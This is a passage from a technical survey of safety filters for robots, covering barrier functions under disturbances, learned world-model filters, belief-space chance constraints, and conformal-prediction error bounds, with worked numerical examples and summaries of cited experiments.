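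An ordinary barrier filter doesn't always have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u,

again with the limit x ≤ 2. Without a disturbance, the command u = 0 is safe, since the state simply decays. Now add a disturbance d to the command. Starting at x = 2, the state still decays if d is below 0.5, but above 0.5 it grows without limit. A slightly larger disturbance turns no violation into an unlimited one.

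To correct for this, they add L_g h, which is −x² here, to the command. The added term pushes back hardest where the command, and therefore the disturbance, has the most effect. It is the squared term of the R-CBF, with γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1. The state then stays within h ≥ −d²/4. This bound is loose here, because the disturbance must exceed 4.5 before the state crosses the line, and a disturbance of 5 moves it only to about x = 2.13.

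A larger γ reduces the overshoot d/γ, but it can increase overshoot when the motors respond slowly. Suppose the ground is level, but the robot's speed approaches the commanded speed with a time constant of 0.5 s, which the filter's model leaves out. A robot that arrives at 1 m/s overshoots the line by about 7 cm with γ = 1 and by about 17 cm with γ = 5. The larger value lets the robot keep its speed for longer and then requires a sharper stop than the motors can deliver. On the slope, the same change would have cut the overshoot from 20 cm to 4 cm. The designer therefore needs to know which error dominates before tuning γ.

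### Planning for the worst disturbance

A robust CBF keeps the robot inside the original set by subtracting the largest possible effect of the disturbance in advance. If an unknown velocity w of size at most W adds to the model, it can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖W, where ∇h is the slope of h. The filter enforces

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖W.

On the rail with γ = 1 and W = 0.2 m/s, this becomes u ≤ 1.8 − x. The robot stops at 2 m if the slope pushes at the full 0.2 m/s, at 1.8 m on a level floor, and at 2.1 m if the push is 0.3 m/s. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that such guarantees depend on specifying the bound properly. Other methods treat the disturbance as random and unbounded, and calculate the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of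 steps.

Safety also depends on where the disturbance acts. Kolathaya and Ames consider disturbances that enter through the motors, which the motors can in principle oppose. A wheeled robot's motors can't oppose a gust that pushes it sideways towards a kerb, because the wheels can't drive it sideways. The condition above still accounts for the gust, but there may be no command that satisfies it. The designer then has to compute a smaller safe set that keeps the robot further from the kerb.

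An error in the braking force also grows with the commanded force. The overloaded robot behaves as the model predicts while it coasts, and the error reaches 2 m/s² only when the filter brakes at full force. A bound on the error measured during gentle driving would be too small for hard braking.

### Learning what the model leaves out

A worst-case bound has to cover the steepest slope in the building, even when the robot is on a level floor. A learned correction can make the filter less conservative. Engineers record how the robot actually moves, subtract the model's prediction, and fit a function to the difference. The filter then uses the corrected model and keeps a margin only for the error that remains.

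If the correction is accurate to within 0.05 m/s everywhere, the robot on the rail stops at 1.95 m on a level floor, where the correction is zero. With a fixed bound of 0.25 m/s, large enough to cover the slope as well, it would stop at 1.75 m.

The two common tools provide different information for this margin. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting functions, returns a correction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near recorded data and large far from it. The filter adds ∇h·μ(x) to its prediction and replaces W with βσ(x), where β is a number chosen for the desired confidence. This makes the robot cautious far from recorded data. But the margin is valid only if the true error varies about as smoothly as the method assumes and the measurement noise is of the assumed kind. For example, if the robot has driven only on the dry floor on both sides of a wet patch,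 the method may predict dry-floor behaviour on the patch with a small σ.

An ordinary neural network returns a correction with no measure of its error. Its designer can measure the remaining error on data held back from training, but must then assume the error will be no larger in use. Hess and colleagues warn that, for any such component, data from the edges of the intended operating conditions are rare and expensive to collect, and conditions can change after training. A safety filter makes such data even rarer because it keeps the robot away from the boundary of the safe set, where the correction matters most.

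### Filters inside a learned world model

For some tasks, such as handling a stack of wooden blocks seen through a camera, there is no usable equation to correct. A latent safety filter instead uses a world model learned from data. In this model, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts how the latent state changes with each action, and a classifier identifies which latent states are failures. The filter computes its reachability value V and a fallback policy entirely from the world model's predictions. At each step, it predicts the result of the nominal action and switches to the fallback policy if V at the predicted state is too low.

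A mistake in the training data can now affect the state, the dynamics and the definition of harm at once. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in training. The world model predicts that a car driving into that region will jump to a safe place, so the filter classifies the action as safe.

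UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the uncertainty of the pooled predictions minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones. The difference mostly reflects disagreement due to missing data, because ordinary randomness appears in every network's prediction. UNISafe treats any imagined step whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure and recomputes V, so the fallback policy steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

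The disagreement has to be measured for the state and action together, because the world model tends to map an unfamiliar combination onto a familiar-looking state. In a second car test, where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only the predicted state recognised 56 per cent of unsafe states. UNISafe recognised 95 per cent, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced that to 43 per cent.

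The largest test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top one resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Filter active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Latent filter trained only on successes | 71 | 28 | 1 | 13.5 |
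| Ordinary latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| UNISafe, simpler disagreement measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter but intervened about five times as often. The simpler measure, which doesn't separate missing data from randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

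Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which failed. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

With a failure rate of one in five, the method does not guarantee safety, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They choose the threshold by a statistical procedure that limits how often the filter flags familiar steps by mistake, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. The prediction can also be wrong for a familiar step. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no new disturbances or visual distractions.

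### A learned barrier on a real robot

Derajić deployed a learned barrier on a delivery robot, using a known model of the robot's motion and a network that approximates the reachability value. In simulation, only 0.16 per cent of the states that the barrier classed as safe led to a violation. That figure measures how well the network learned the model, but not how accurately the model describes the robot.

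In each of ten trials on the real robot, one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. The robot avoided collision every time, but in a representative run the barrier value fell slightly below zero while the pedestrians passed. Derajić suggests several possible causes. Training used an ideal model of the robot's motion, whereas the real robot steers by skidding and its speed controller lags. Estimates of the pedestrians' positions were noisy and late, and the robot held each command until the next update. The filter could also use slack to violate the barrier condition. The trials had no baseline and did not separate these causes.

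To compensate for such errors, Derajić trained the barrier with robot and pedestrian radii 5 cm larger than the real ones. The network can only subtract from the distance between robot and pedestrian, so a barrier value of −3 cm means that the enlarged outlines overlap by at most 3 cm. The overlap is less than the padding, so the real outlines do not touch. This holds only if the estimated positions are accurate.

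### Why the two errors are hard to separate

The robot's software can't observe a disturbance directly. It can only compare the motion it commanded with the motion it estimates. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error on the rail. Since dx/dt = u + d, the estimate changes as

dx̂/dt = u + d − de/dt.

The software can determine only the combination d − de/dt, where d is the disturbance and e is the estimation error. It therefore cannot detect a constant estimation error or distinguish a drifting one from a disturbance.

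Suppose the estimate moves towards the line 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, with γ = 1. A slope pushing the robot or an error in the estimate could cause this, and the recorded data would be identical. If a slope is pushing the robot, it stops at 2.2 m, past the line. If the floor is level and the estimate is moving faster than the robot, the estimate still settles at 2.2 m, but the filter is then commanding −0.2 m/s and the real robot is backing away from the line.

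The two errors can also cancel. If the robot slides down the slope at 0.2 m/s without turning its wheels, and estimates its position from wheel sensors alone, then d and de/dt are both 0.2. The estimate matches the model exactly and settles at 2 m, while the robot keeps sliding past the line and its overshoot grows without limit. With accurate position measurements, the same disturbance would cause a 20 cm overshoot.

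Input-to-state safety can cover measurement errors too, as in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020), where the larger set depends on the size of e. A designer can then use a single margin for both kinds of error, but only if e stays bounded. On the slope, e grows for as long as the robot slides. A laser scanner that measures the distance to a fixed wall would keep e small, so the filter would detect the slide and command the robot to reverse against it.

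## Uncertain states: beliefs and chance constraints

An error bound only separates possible states from impossible ones. Most estimators on real robots instead compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the robot's possible states, given its measurements. The usual noise models give every state some probability, however small, so a filter that uses a belief can't guarantee that the robot will stay in the safe set. It can only keep the probability of leaving below a level that the designer chooses.

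### The Kalman filter's belief

The Kalman filter is the standard way to compute a belief, which it represents as a Gaussian, or bell curve. The mean μ is the best estimate, and the covariance describes how far and in which directions the true state is likely to lie from that estimate. On the rail, the covariance is a single number, the variance σ², and its square root σ is the standard deviation.

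Between measurements, the Kalman filter moves the mean as the commands should have moved the robot, and raises the variance to allow for disturbances. When a position measurement z arrives from a sensor with noise variance r, it computes

K = σ²/(σ² + r), new mean = μ + K(z − μ), new variance = (1 − K)σ².

If σ is 0.1 m and the sensor noise has the same standard deviation, the Kalman gain K is 0.5, so the mean moves halfway to the measurement and σ falls to 0.07 m.

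The new variance doesn't depend on the measurement z. It comes entirely from the noise figures the engineers supplied, so the computed σ falls by the same amount whether z agrees with the prediction or is a metre away from it. For robots with nonlinear motion, engineers use the extended Kalman filter, which applies the same steps to a linear approximation around the mean.

### What each measure of risk counts

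A chance constraint requires that h(x) ≥ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed risk. For a Gaussian belief on the rail, this becomes

2 − μ ≥ kσ,

where k is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. For a risk of 1 per cent, k is 2.33. With σ = 0.1 m the margin is 0.23 m, and the mean may not go beyond 1.77 m.

Value-at-risk (VaR) expresses the same requirement as a distance. At the 1 per cent level, VaR is the margin the robot has in at least 99 per cent of cases. If the mean is 1.7 m, the VaR is 0.3 − 0.23 = 0.07 m. Requiring a VaR of at least zero is equivalent to the chance constraint. Both constraints limit how often the robot crosses the line, but not how far past it the robot goes.

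Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average margin over the worst 1 per cent of cases, so it also accounts for how far past the line the robot might be. Suppose the belief gives a 0.5 per cent chance that the robot is 5 m past the line, and otherwise puts it 0.2 m short. The chance constraint at 1 per cent allows this. Half of the worst 1 per cent of cases have a margin of −5 m and the other half have a margin of 0.2 m, so the CVaR is −2.4 m. A filter that requires a non-negative CVaR would intervene.

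The difference is small for a Gaussian belief, where the CVaR margin at 1 per cent is 2.67σ, or 0.27 m. A non-negative CVaR implies the chance constraint, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a margin of 0.25 m satisfies only the chance constraint. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) wrongly treats the two as equivalent, which makes its filter stricter than its stated risk level.

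### A barrier function on the belief

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, apply the barrier condition to the belief itself. On the rail, their barrier function would be

h_b = 2 − μ − kσ,

which is the VaR. The filter knows μ and σ exactly, since it computes them, so the uncertainty about the state no longer stands in the way of the theorem. Between measurements both numbers change predictably. If the variance grows at a rate q, the barrier condition becomes

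u ≤ γ(2 − μ − kσ) − kq/(2σ).

The last term accounts for growing uncertainty. With σ = 0.1 m and q = 0.01 m² per second, the term equals 0.12 m/s, so a robot at the boundary must back away at that speed even though nothing is pushing it forward.

The belief over a quadrotor's 12 state variables consists of 90 numbers, but the quadratic program still chooses only the motor commands, which keeps the method fast.

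Each measurement makes the belief jump. The variance shrinks, which helps, but the mean shifts unpredictably, possibly towards the line. Vahs and colleagues consider a drone moving in one dimension, with a prior variance of 0.3, a sensor variance of 0.1 and an allowed risk of 1 per cent. They calculate that if the belief is on the boundary of its safe set when the measurement arrives, the jump has a 9 per cent chance of taking it outside.

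This is consistent with the 1 per cent risk. If the belief is accurate, the risk before a measurement equals the average risk after it, taken over all the measurements that could have arrived. After most measurements the risk is below 1 per cent, and after some it is above. When it jumps above, the filter needs time to steer the belief back, and the robot exceeds the allowed risk until then. A second margin can make such jumps rare. In the drone example, keeping the chance of a bad jump to 1 per cent adds 0.47 m to an existing margin of 1.27 m.

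Vahs and colleagues tested both versions of the belief filter in 100 simulations of a wheeled robot that had to pass a round obstacle with a collision risk of at most 1 per cent. The robot collided once without the second margin and never with it. It collided three times under an earlier stochastic barrier filter that assumes continuous measurements, and three times under a predictive controller that plans with the same chance constraint. The predictive controller reached the goal soonest, but took 0.35 seconds to compute each step, compared with under 2 milliseconds for the belief filter. Because the collision counts are so small, only the difference in computing time is clear.

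The same researchers flew a small quadrotor 20 times through a U-shaped corridor in which the sensor's noise and update rate changed from one stretch to the next. None of the flights collided, while an ordinary CBF that used only the mean did not keep the drone within the limits. The researchers had created the measurement noise by adding Gaussian noise to accurate motion-capture data, so the Kalman filter's assumption about the sensor was true by construction. In a second test, the drone measured only its velocity, a fan blew on it, and an operator tried to steer it out of its permitted box. As its position estimate became less certain, the safety filter held it closer to the centre, and it stayed in the box throughout.

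### Beliefs with more than one peak

A particle filter can represent the belief that a robot is in one of two adjacent corridors, which a Gaussian can't. It stores the belief as a few thousand sample states, called particles, and moves each one according to the robot's model. At every measurement, it resamples the particles in proportion to how likely the reading would be from each state.

Vahs and Tumova (2023), in *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, built a particle-based belief filter that uses CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst particles. They simulated a robot that located itself from noisy measurements of its distance to an antenna and began with a belief split between two places. In 100 runs, the robot entered the forbidden area 46 times when the filter used the mean of the particles and 42 times when it used the most likely particle. The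 mean of two separate clusters can fall between them, where the robot almost certainly isn't. With CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of particles, the robot entered the area twice, and with the worst 5 per cent it never did.

Another baseline used Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of large errors for any distribution with a given variance. It also had no violations, but its average clearance from the forbidden area was 2.45, compared with 1.71 for the stricter CVaR filter. In the rail example, a designer who knows only the mean and σ = 0.1 m needs a margin of 1.0 m for a 1 per cent risk, using the one-sided form of the inequality. Assuming a Gaussian distribution reduces the margin to 0.23 m.

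Estimating CVaR from particles introduces sampling error. In a test where the true CVaR was known, the value computed directly from 100 particles was too optimistic every time, and with 5,000 particles it was too optimistic about half the time. Vahs and Tumova therefore subtract a statistical allowance that shrinks as the number of particles grows. They also ran the filter on a wheeled robot with its laser scanners cut off, so that it had to rely on odometry. The estimated position moved gradually away from the forbidden area as the particles spread out. This trial shows that the filter responds to uncertainty, but not that the robot was safe, because there was no independent measurement of its true position.

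### Safe at each instant or safe for the whole mission

A chance constraint that allows a 1 per cent risk at each instant can allow a risk of anywhere from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent over a mission. If the robot's error stays the same throughout, the chance of ever crossing the safety boundary is 1 per cent. If the errors at 1,000 successive checks are independent, the robot will almost certainly cross it at least once, since the chance of never crossing is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. Real errors lie between these two cases, because a position error usually lasts for many checks.

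By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. A designer who wants a total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps can therefore allow 0.001 per cent at each, which raises k from 2.33 to 4.26 and the margin from 0.23 m to 0.43 m. At 50 checks a second, 1,000 steps last only 20 seconds, but a full hour would need a margin of only 0.53 m because the tail of a Gaussian falls so steeply. The calculation covers only the moments of checking, so the robot could still cross the line and return between two checks.

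*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) closes that gap with particles. For each particle, it records the smallest margin since the last measurement. With 1,000 particles and an allowed risk δ of 1 per cent, the filter requires that 991 particles have stayed in the safe set since then. This count comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The guarantee then covers every instant between two measurements, and the probability of staying safe throughout M such intervals is at least (1 − δ)^M.

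This number falls quickly. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot could find out where it was only by bumping into walls. The researchers had to allow a risk of 10 per cent per interval, because the robot would not have moved at all with a lower limit. With five measurements a second and runs of up to 10 seconds, the guarantee for a full run is 0.9 to the power 50, or 0.5 per cent. The robot stayed safe in 87 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the method's settings. The guarantee for a full run is therefore correct but very weak, and the evidence for safety in this task comes from the simulations. A guarantee of 99 per cent over the same 50 intervals would need a risk of 0.02 per cent per interval, and certifying a risk that small with the counting rule takes at least about 5,000 particles.

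The theorem also assumes that no measurement turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests, but the 2023 drone calculation shows that it is not always rare when the belief is near the boundary.

The 2026 work also shows that a belief filter alone may not get a robot to its goal. In a task where the robot measured its distance to an antenna, a simple controller with the safety filter stayed safe in 98 of 100 runs but reached the goal in only 5. The belief was too wide for the robot to pass the forbidden area, and the controller did not steer it towards better measurements. With an added controller, learned by trial and error, that steers towards informative places, the robot succeeded in 95 runs. With this added controller but no safety filter, it stayed safe in only 41. In a test of the full system, a floating platform built to imitate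 a spacecraft bumped into a wall to narrow down its position, then went through a corridor that had been too narrow for its earlier belief.

A different approach bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set without adding up risks step by step. Suppose the margin h can never exceed some value M, and the filter ensures that the expected margin after each step is at least a times the present one, for a number a slightly below 1. Starting from a margin h₀, the probability that h becomes negative within N steps is then at most

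1 − a^N h₀/M.

This follows from Ville's inequality, a theorem about random quantities that don't rise on average. Cosner, who led the Segway experiment, later applied it with co-authors to safety filters for robots that face random disturbances. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent over 1,000 steps requires a ≥ 0.99999, even if the robot starts with the largest possible margin. An ordinary barrier condition with γ = 1 per second, checked 50 times a second, gives a = 0.98, which makes the bound practically 100 per cent.

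The bound is so loose because it doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance. Cosner and co-authors therefore also derived a version from Freedman's inequality, which takes the variance of the disturbance into account and doesn't require the margin to have a maximum. Both results treat the state as known, so a robot that works from an estimate has to allow for its estimation error separately.

### An unknown number of moving objects

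Beliefs can describe obstacles or people's intentions as well as the robot's own position. Obstacles add a difficulty because the robot may not know how many there are or which measurement came from which obstacle. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, use an estimator that doesn't track objects individually. It uses weighted particles, and their total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. If the number of objects in a region follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ, the region is empty with probability e^(−Λ).

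The filter limits the expected number of objects in the region where an object would violate the safety condition. For an allowed risk of 5 per cent, this number must stay below 0.051. With four objects and 3,000 particles, at most 38 particles can be in the region.

In 100 simulations, a robot had to keep four moving objects within its field of view. It lost sight of at least one in 49 runs when the filter used the average position of each cluster of particles, and in 31 runs when it used the heaviest particle in each. With the full belief, it failed in 5 runs at an allowed risk of 20 per cent and in none at 1 per cent. In a second set of simulations, where a robot had to avoid moving obstacles, the collision rate fell from between 19 and 64 per cent to at most 1 per cent. The baseline assumed that obstacles stand still, so much of this gain comes from estimating their speed.

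The researchers then tested the filter in a tank on an underwater robot with a sonar. The filtered robot avoided an approaching obstacle in time, while the baseline became unsafe. The filtered robot also kept its distance from wooden laths and another underwater vehicle while an operator steered it towards them. Motion capture supplied the robot's own position, and slack allowed the filter to violate the barrier condition in these trials, so they demonstrate the method but don't test its probabilistic guarantee.

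A measurement can also reveal an object that is already inside the forbidden region, and no command can undo that. Han and colleagues allow for such jumps in estimated risk by running the filter at a stricter risk level than the one they guarantee. If the filter runs at 1 per cent to guarantee 5 per cent, the expected number of objects in the region can rise by 0.041 at a measurement without breaking the guarantee. One newly detected object eventually raises it by about 1. The margin therefore covers noise in the estimate, but not a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

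### When the belief is wrong

All of these probabilities are calculated from the belief, so they hold only if the belief is calibrated, meaning that the true state lies inside the 99 per cent region 99 per cent of the time. Vahs and colleagues (2023) leave the mismatch between the computed and the true belief to future work. For the Gaussian margin, the table gives the true risk at a single check when the Kalman filter reports σ = 0.1 m but the real spread is larger.

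| True σ (m) | Risk with the 0.23 m margin (%) | Risk with the 0.43 m margin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 0.019 |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 1.6 |

If the true σ is twice the reported one, the 0.23 m margin gives a risk of 12 per cent instead of the 1 per cent the designer asked for. The larger margin still gives a lower risk, but that risk is more than 1,600 times what the designer asked for, and the union bound over 1,000 steps no longer limits the total risk. A stricter risk limit depends on a point further out in the tail of the distribution, where an error in σ changes the probability by a larger factor.

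Walia and colleagues show how a Kalman filter can become overconfident. They simulated a sensor whose error grows with the quantity it measures, as can happen in vision systems based on neural networks. They then compared an extended Kalman filter that assumed constant noise with one that modelled the growth. In a steering task with very rare measurements, the constant-noise filter estimated a smaller uncertainty (0.128 against 0.301 on the same scale), but nearly 14 per cent of its runs failed, typically after large estimation errors. None of the other filter's runs failed.

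In a simpler task, the robot moved along a line and had to keep its position below 5, using a sensor that read about 10 per cent too high. Under the constant-noise version, the estimated position went slightly over the limit, but the true position never exceeded 4.64. The sensor's bias happened to be in the safe direction, and with a sensor that read 10 per cent low, the robot would have passed the limit. The better version was also given the simulated sensor's bias and noise, which no one would know so precisely on a real robot.

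Correlated errors cause overconfidence even when the noise figure for each reading is right, because the Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are independent. Suppose a robot with no other information measures its distance to a wall four times, and σ is 0.2 m for each reading. The Kalman filter computes a combined σ of 0.2/√4 = 0.1 m. If the map shows the wall in the wrong place, all four readings share the same error and the true σ is still 0.2 m, which is the 12 per cent case in the table. After 100 readings, the true σ remains 0.2 m but the computed σ is 0.02 m, so the margin is 5 cm and the true risk at each check is 41 per cent.

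Engineers can check a Kalman filter while it runs by comparing the gaps between predicted and actual measurements with the spread the filter calculates for them. This reveals a sensor that is noisier than stated, but not the misplaced wall, because the predictions and measurements are wrong by the same amount and the gaps look normal.

Wrong data association, matching a measurement to the wrong object, can cause much larger errors. If a corridor has two identical doorways 3 m apart and the software matches its scans to the wrong one, the mean settles 3 m from the true position while σ stays small. Neither margin in the table would help. A particle filter can keep both possibilities open, but if resampling removes all the particles near the true position, later measurements can't restore them unless the software scatters new ones. Han and colleagues use an estimator that doesn't match measurements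 to individual obstacles, but they assume the robot's own position is known.

Recorded data can reveal an overconfident belief, but only for moderate risks. To confirm with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is at most 1 per cent, a team needs about 300 independent checks without a violation. For the 0.001 per cent behind the 0.43 m margin, it needs about 300,000, and successive readings from one drive are far from independent. In practice, the designer assumes the shape of the distribution that far out without checking it against data. Conformal prediction sets the margin directly from recorded errors and doesn't need a noise model.

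## Calibrating error bounds from data: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into an error bound. A team runs the robot's estimator or detector on calibration cases with known correct outputs, for example from motion capture, and scores the error in each case. It then sorts the scores and picks one near the top as the bound. The method works with any estimator, including a neural network too large to analyse. Its guarantee depends on how closely the calibration cases resemble the ones the robot meets later.

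### The rank of the next error

Most engineers use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the data that trained the estimator. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the recipe. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate δ, the bound ε is the score in position

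⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and δ = 0.1 the position is 90, so ε is the 90th smallest error.

The claim is that the error in a new case is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It rests on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so that every reordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The proof takes four steps:

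1. Put the new score among the n calibration scores, and suppose that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal.
2. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1).
4. For k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, this probability is at least 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise the probability. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the estimator, so a poor estimator still gets correct coverage, but with a large ε. The belief filter of Vahs and colleagues used the same rule when it required 991 of 1,000 particles to stay safe.

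The designer chooses the score. On the rail, only an estimate that is too low is dangerous, so x − x̂ is a suitable score. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.3 m, the filter enforces u ≤ γ(1.7 − x̂). The score can also be the error divided by the Kalman filter's σ, which makes the margin ε times σ. If the reported σ is half the true one, the scores double, and the margin for a 1 per cent risk is about 4.65 reported standard deviations instead of 2.33. This corrects the overconfidence only if the calibration runs include its cause, such as a wall in the wrong place on the map.

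High coverage needs many cases. For 99.9 per cent coverage, the position given by the recipe is at most n only if n is at least 999. With fewer cases, the recipe gives no finite bound, so a filter would have no margin to use.

### One calibration set

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over both new cases and calibration sets, but a team usually calibrates once. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)δ rounded down. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, coverage has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Nearly half of these sets give less than 90 per cent coverage, and about one in six gives less than 87 per cent. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

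Farid, Snyder and colleagues saw this variation as a reason to prefer PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022). A PAC-Bayes bound holds with a chosen confidence for the training set the team has. The bound adds a penalty to the error rate measured in training, and this penalty shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. At 99 per cent confidence, their formula gives a penalty of at least 20 percentage points with 99 cases and 2 points with 10,000, whereas conformal prediction overshoots its target by at most 1/(n + 1) with n calibration cases. In a toy problem with a 5 per cent limit, the conformal predictors met the limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. Farid and colleagues considered a conformal method with high confidence over calibration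 sets impractical except in very simple settings.

In split conformal prediction, a team can get that confidence from the Beta formula just by taking a higher-ranked score, as two of the same researchers did in 2024, but this requires more data. For 99.9 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs about 3,000 cases and must use the largest error among them as its bound.

### Enlarging obstacles until they cover the real ones

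*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a navigation method tested on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot walking through rooms of chairs. A pre-trained neural network draws a three-dimensional box around each chair it detects, but boxes may be too small, misplaced or missing. The method enlarges every box by a fixed amount and passes the enlarged boxes to a planner with a safety filter.

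The researchers calibrated the enlargement in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. In each room, they ran the detector from the same 2,000 robot positions. A room's score is the smallest enlargement with which the boxes covered every visible chair from every position. If the network misses a chair completely, another box has to grow until it covers that chair, which makes the score large.

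They allowed misses in up to 15 per cent of rooms and wanted that limit to hold with 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration set. By the Beta formula, this requires about the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, compared with the 341st in the basic recipe. The resulting margin adds 0.73 m to each side of a box, so a chair half a metre wide blocks nearly 2 m.

The robot regains much of that space as it moves, because it treats a spot as blocked only if every set of boxes so far has covered it. The blocked area shrinks towards the chairs as the robot sees them from several sides. This is sound because, in a room where the enlarged boxes cover the chairs from every position, the overlap of those boxes also covers the chairs.

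With 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the method guarantees that at least 85 per cent of new rooms are free of collisions. The guarantee holds for any planner that keeps to space known to be free and avoids states from which a collision is inevitable. It does not limit what happens in the remaining rooms. A stricter target would need larger boxes, and even setting their size by the largest of the 400 scores would guarantee only about 98.9 per cent of rooms at this confidence. The method assumes that the obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position. The calibration covers only objects in the camera's view, so the planner has to treat hidden space as unknown.

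In 100 new simulated rooms the robot never collided, though it reached the goal slightly less often than with other methods. In the hardware test, it was safe in 27 of 30 real arrangements of chairs (90 per cent). A baseline calibrated the average error over rooms and positions, and so enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 m. With this baseline, the robot misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The methods clearly differ, but 27 safe runs out of 30 are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 24 per cent. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

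Retraining the detector on some of the 400 rooms can reduce the enlargement, but those rooms can't then be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the enlargement fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94 per cent of simulated rooms. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached the goal in 76 per cent. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by reusing the training data for calibration, but it usually requires a lot of computation. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found a version that requires little computation and used it to calibrate a warning system from a small number of recorded failures.

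### One score for a whole run

A bound that holds 95 per cent of the time at each step can fail at some point in almost every run, just as a chance constraint at each instant doesn't limit the risk over a whole mission. Readings within a run are also not exchangeable, because an error at one moment usually persists into the next. Treating each run as a single case, scored by its largest error, solves both problems.

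Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) built a safety filter on this idea in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*. A control barrier–value function combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a barrier function. It modifies the reachability value V, computed for the worst disturbance, by multiplying a margin s seconds ahead by e^(γs). This keeps the safe set the same as for V and makes the function satisfy a barrier condition, so a quadratic program can use it.

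Their robot measures only its position, with noise, and estimates its speed. The method has these steps:

- In 500 simulated runs of 5 seconds, record the largest distance between the true state and the estimate at any sampling time, every 0.02 seconds. With δ = 0.05, the bound is the 476th smallest of these distances, which was 0.0742.
- Add an allowance for how much the error can grow between two samples.
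- Replace the safety margin at the estimate by the lowest margin at any state within the bound. For an obstacle, this amounts to enlarging it.
- Compute the barrier–value function for the estimate instead of the true state, treating the corrections from new measurements as a bounded disturbance.

If the true state starts safe and the estimate starts inside the computed safe set, then with probability at least 95 per cent the true state stays safe throughout the 5 seconds. The true state is needed only during calibration.

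Scoring each run as a whole takes far fewer runs than calibrating each time step separately. Dividing a 5 per cent risk across 250 time steps leaves 0.02 per cent for each, which requires at least 4,999 runs. A single 95 per cent bound per run requires only 19, although coverage would vary widely between calibration sets that small. The guarantee covers only one horizon. A minute contains twelve horizons, and a union bound over them guarantees only 40 per cent coverage for the whole minute.

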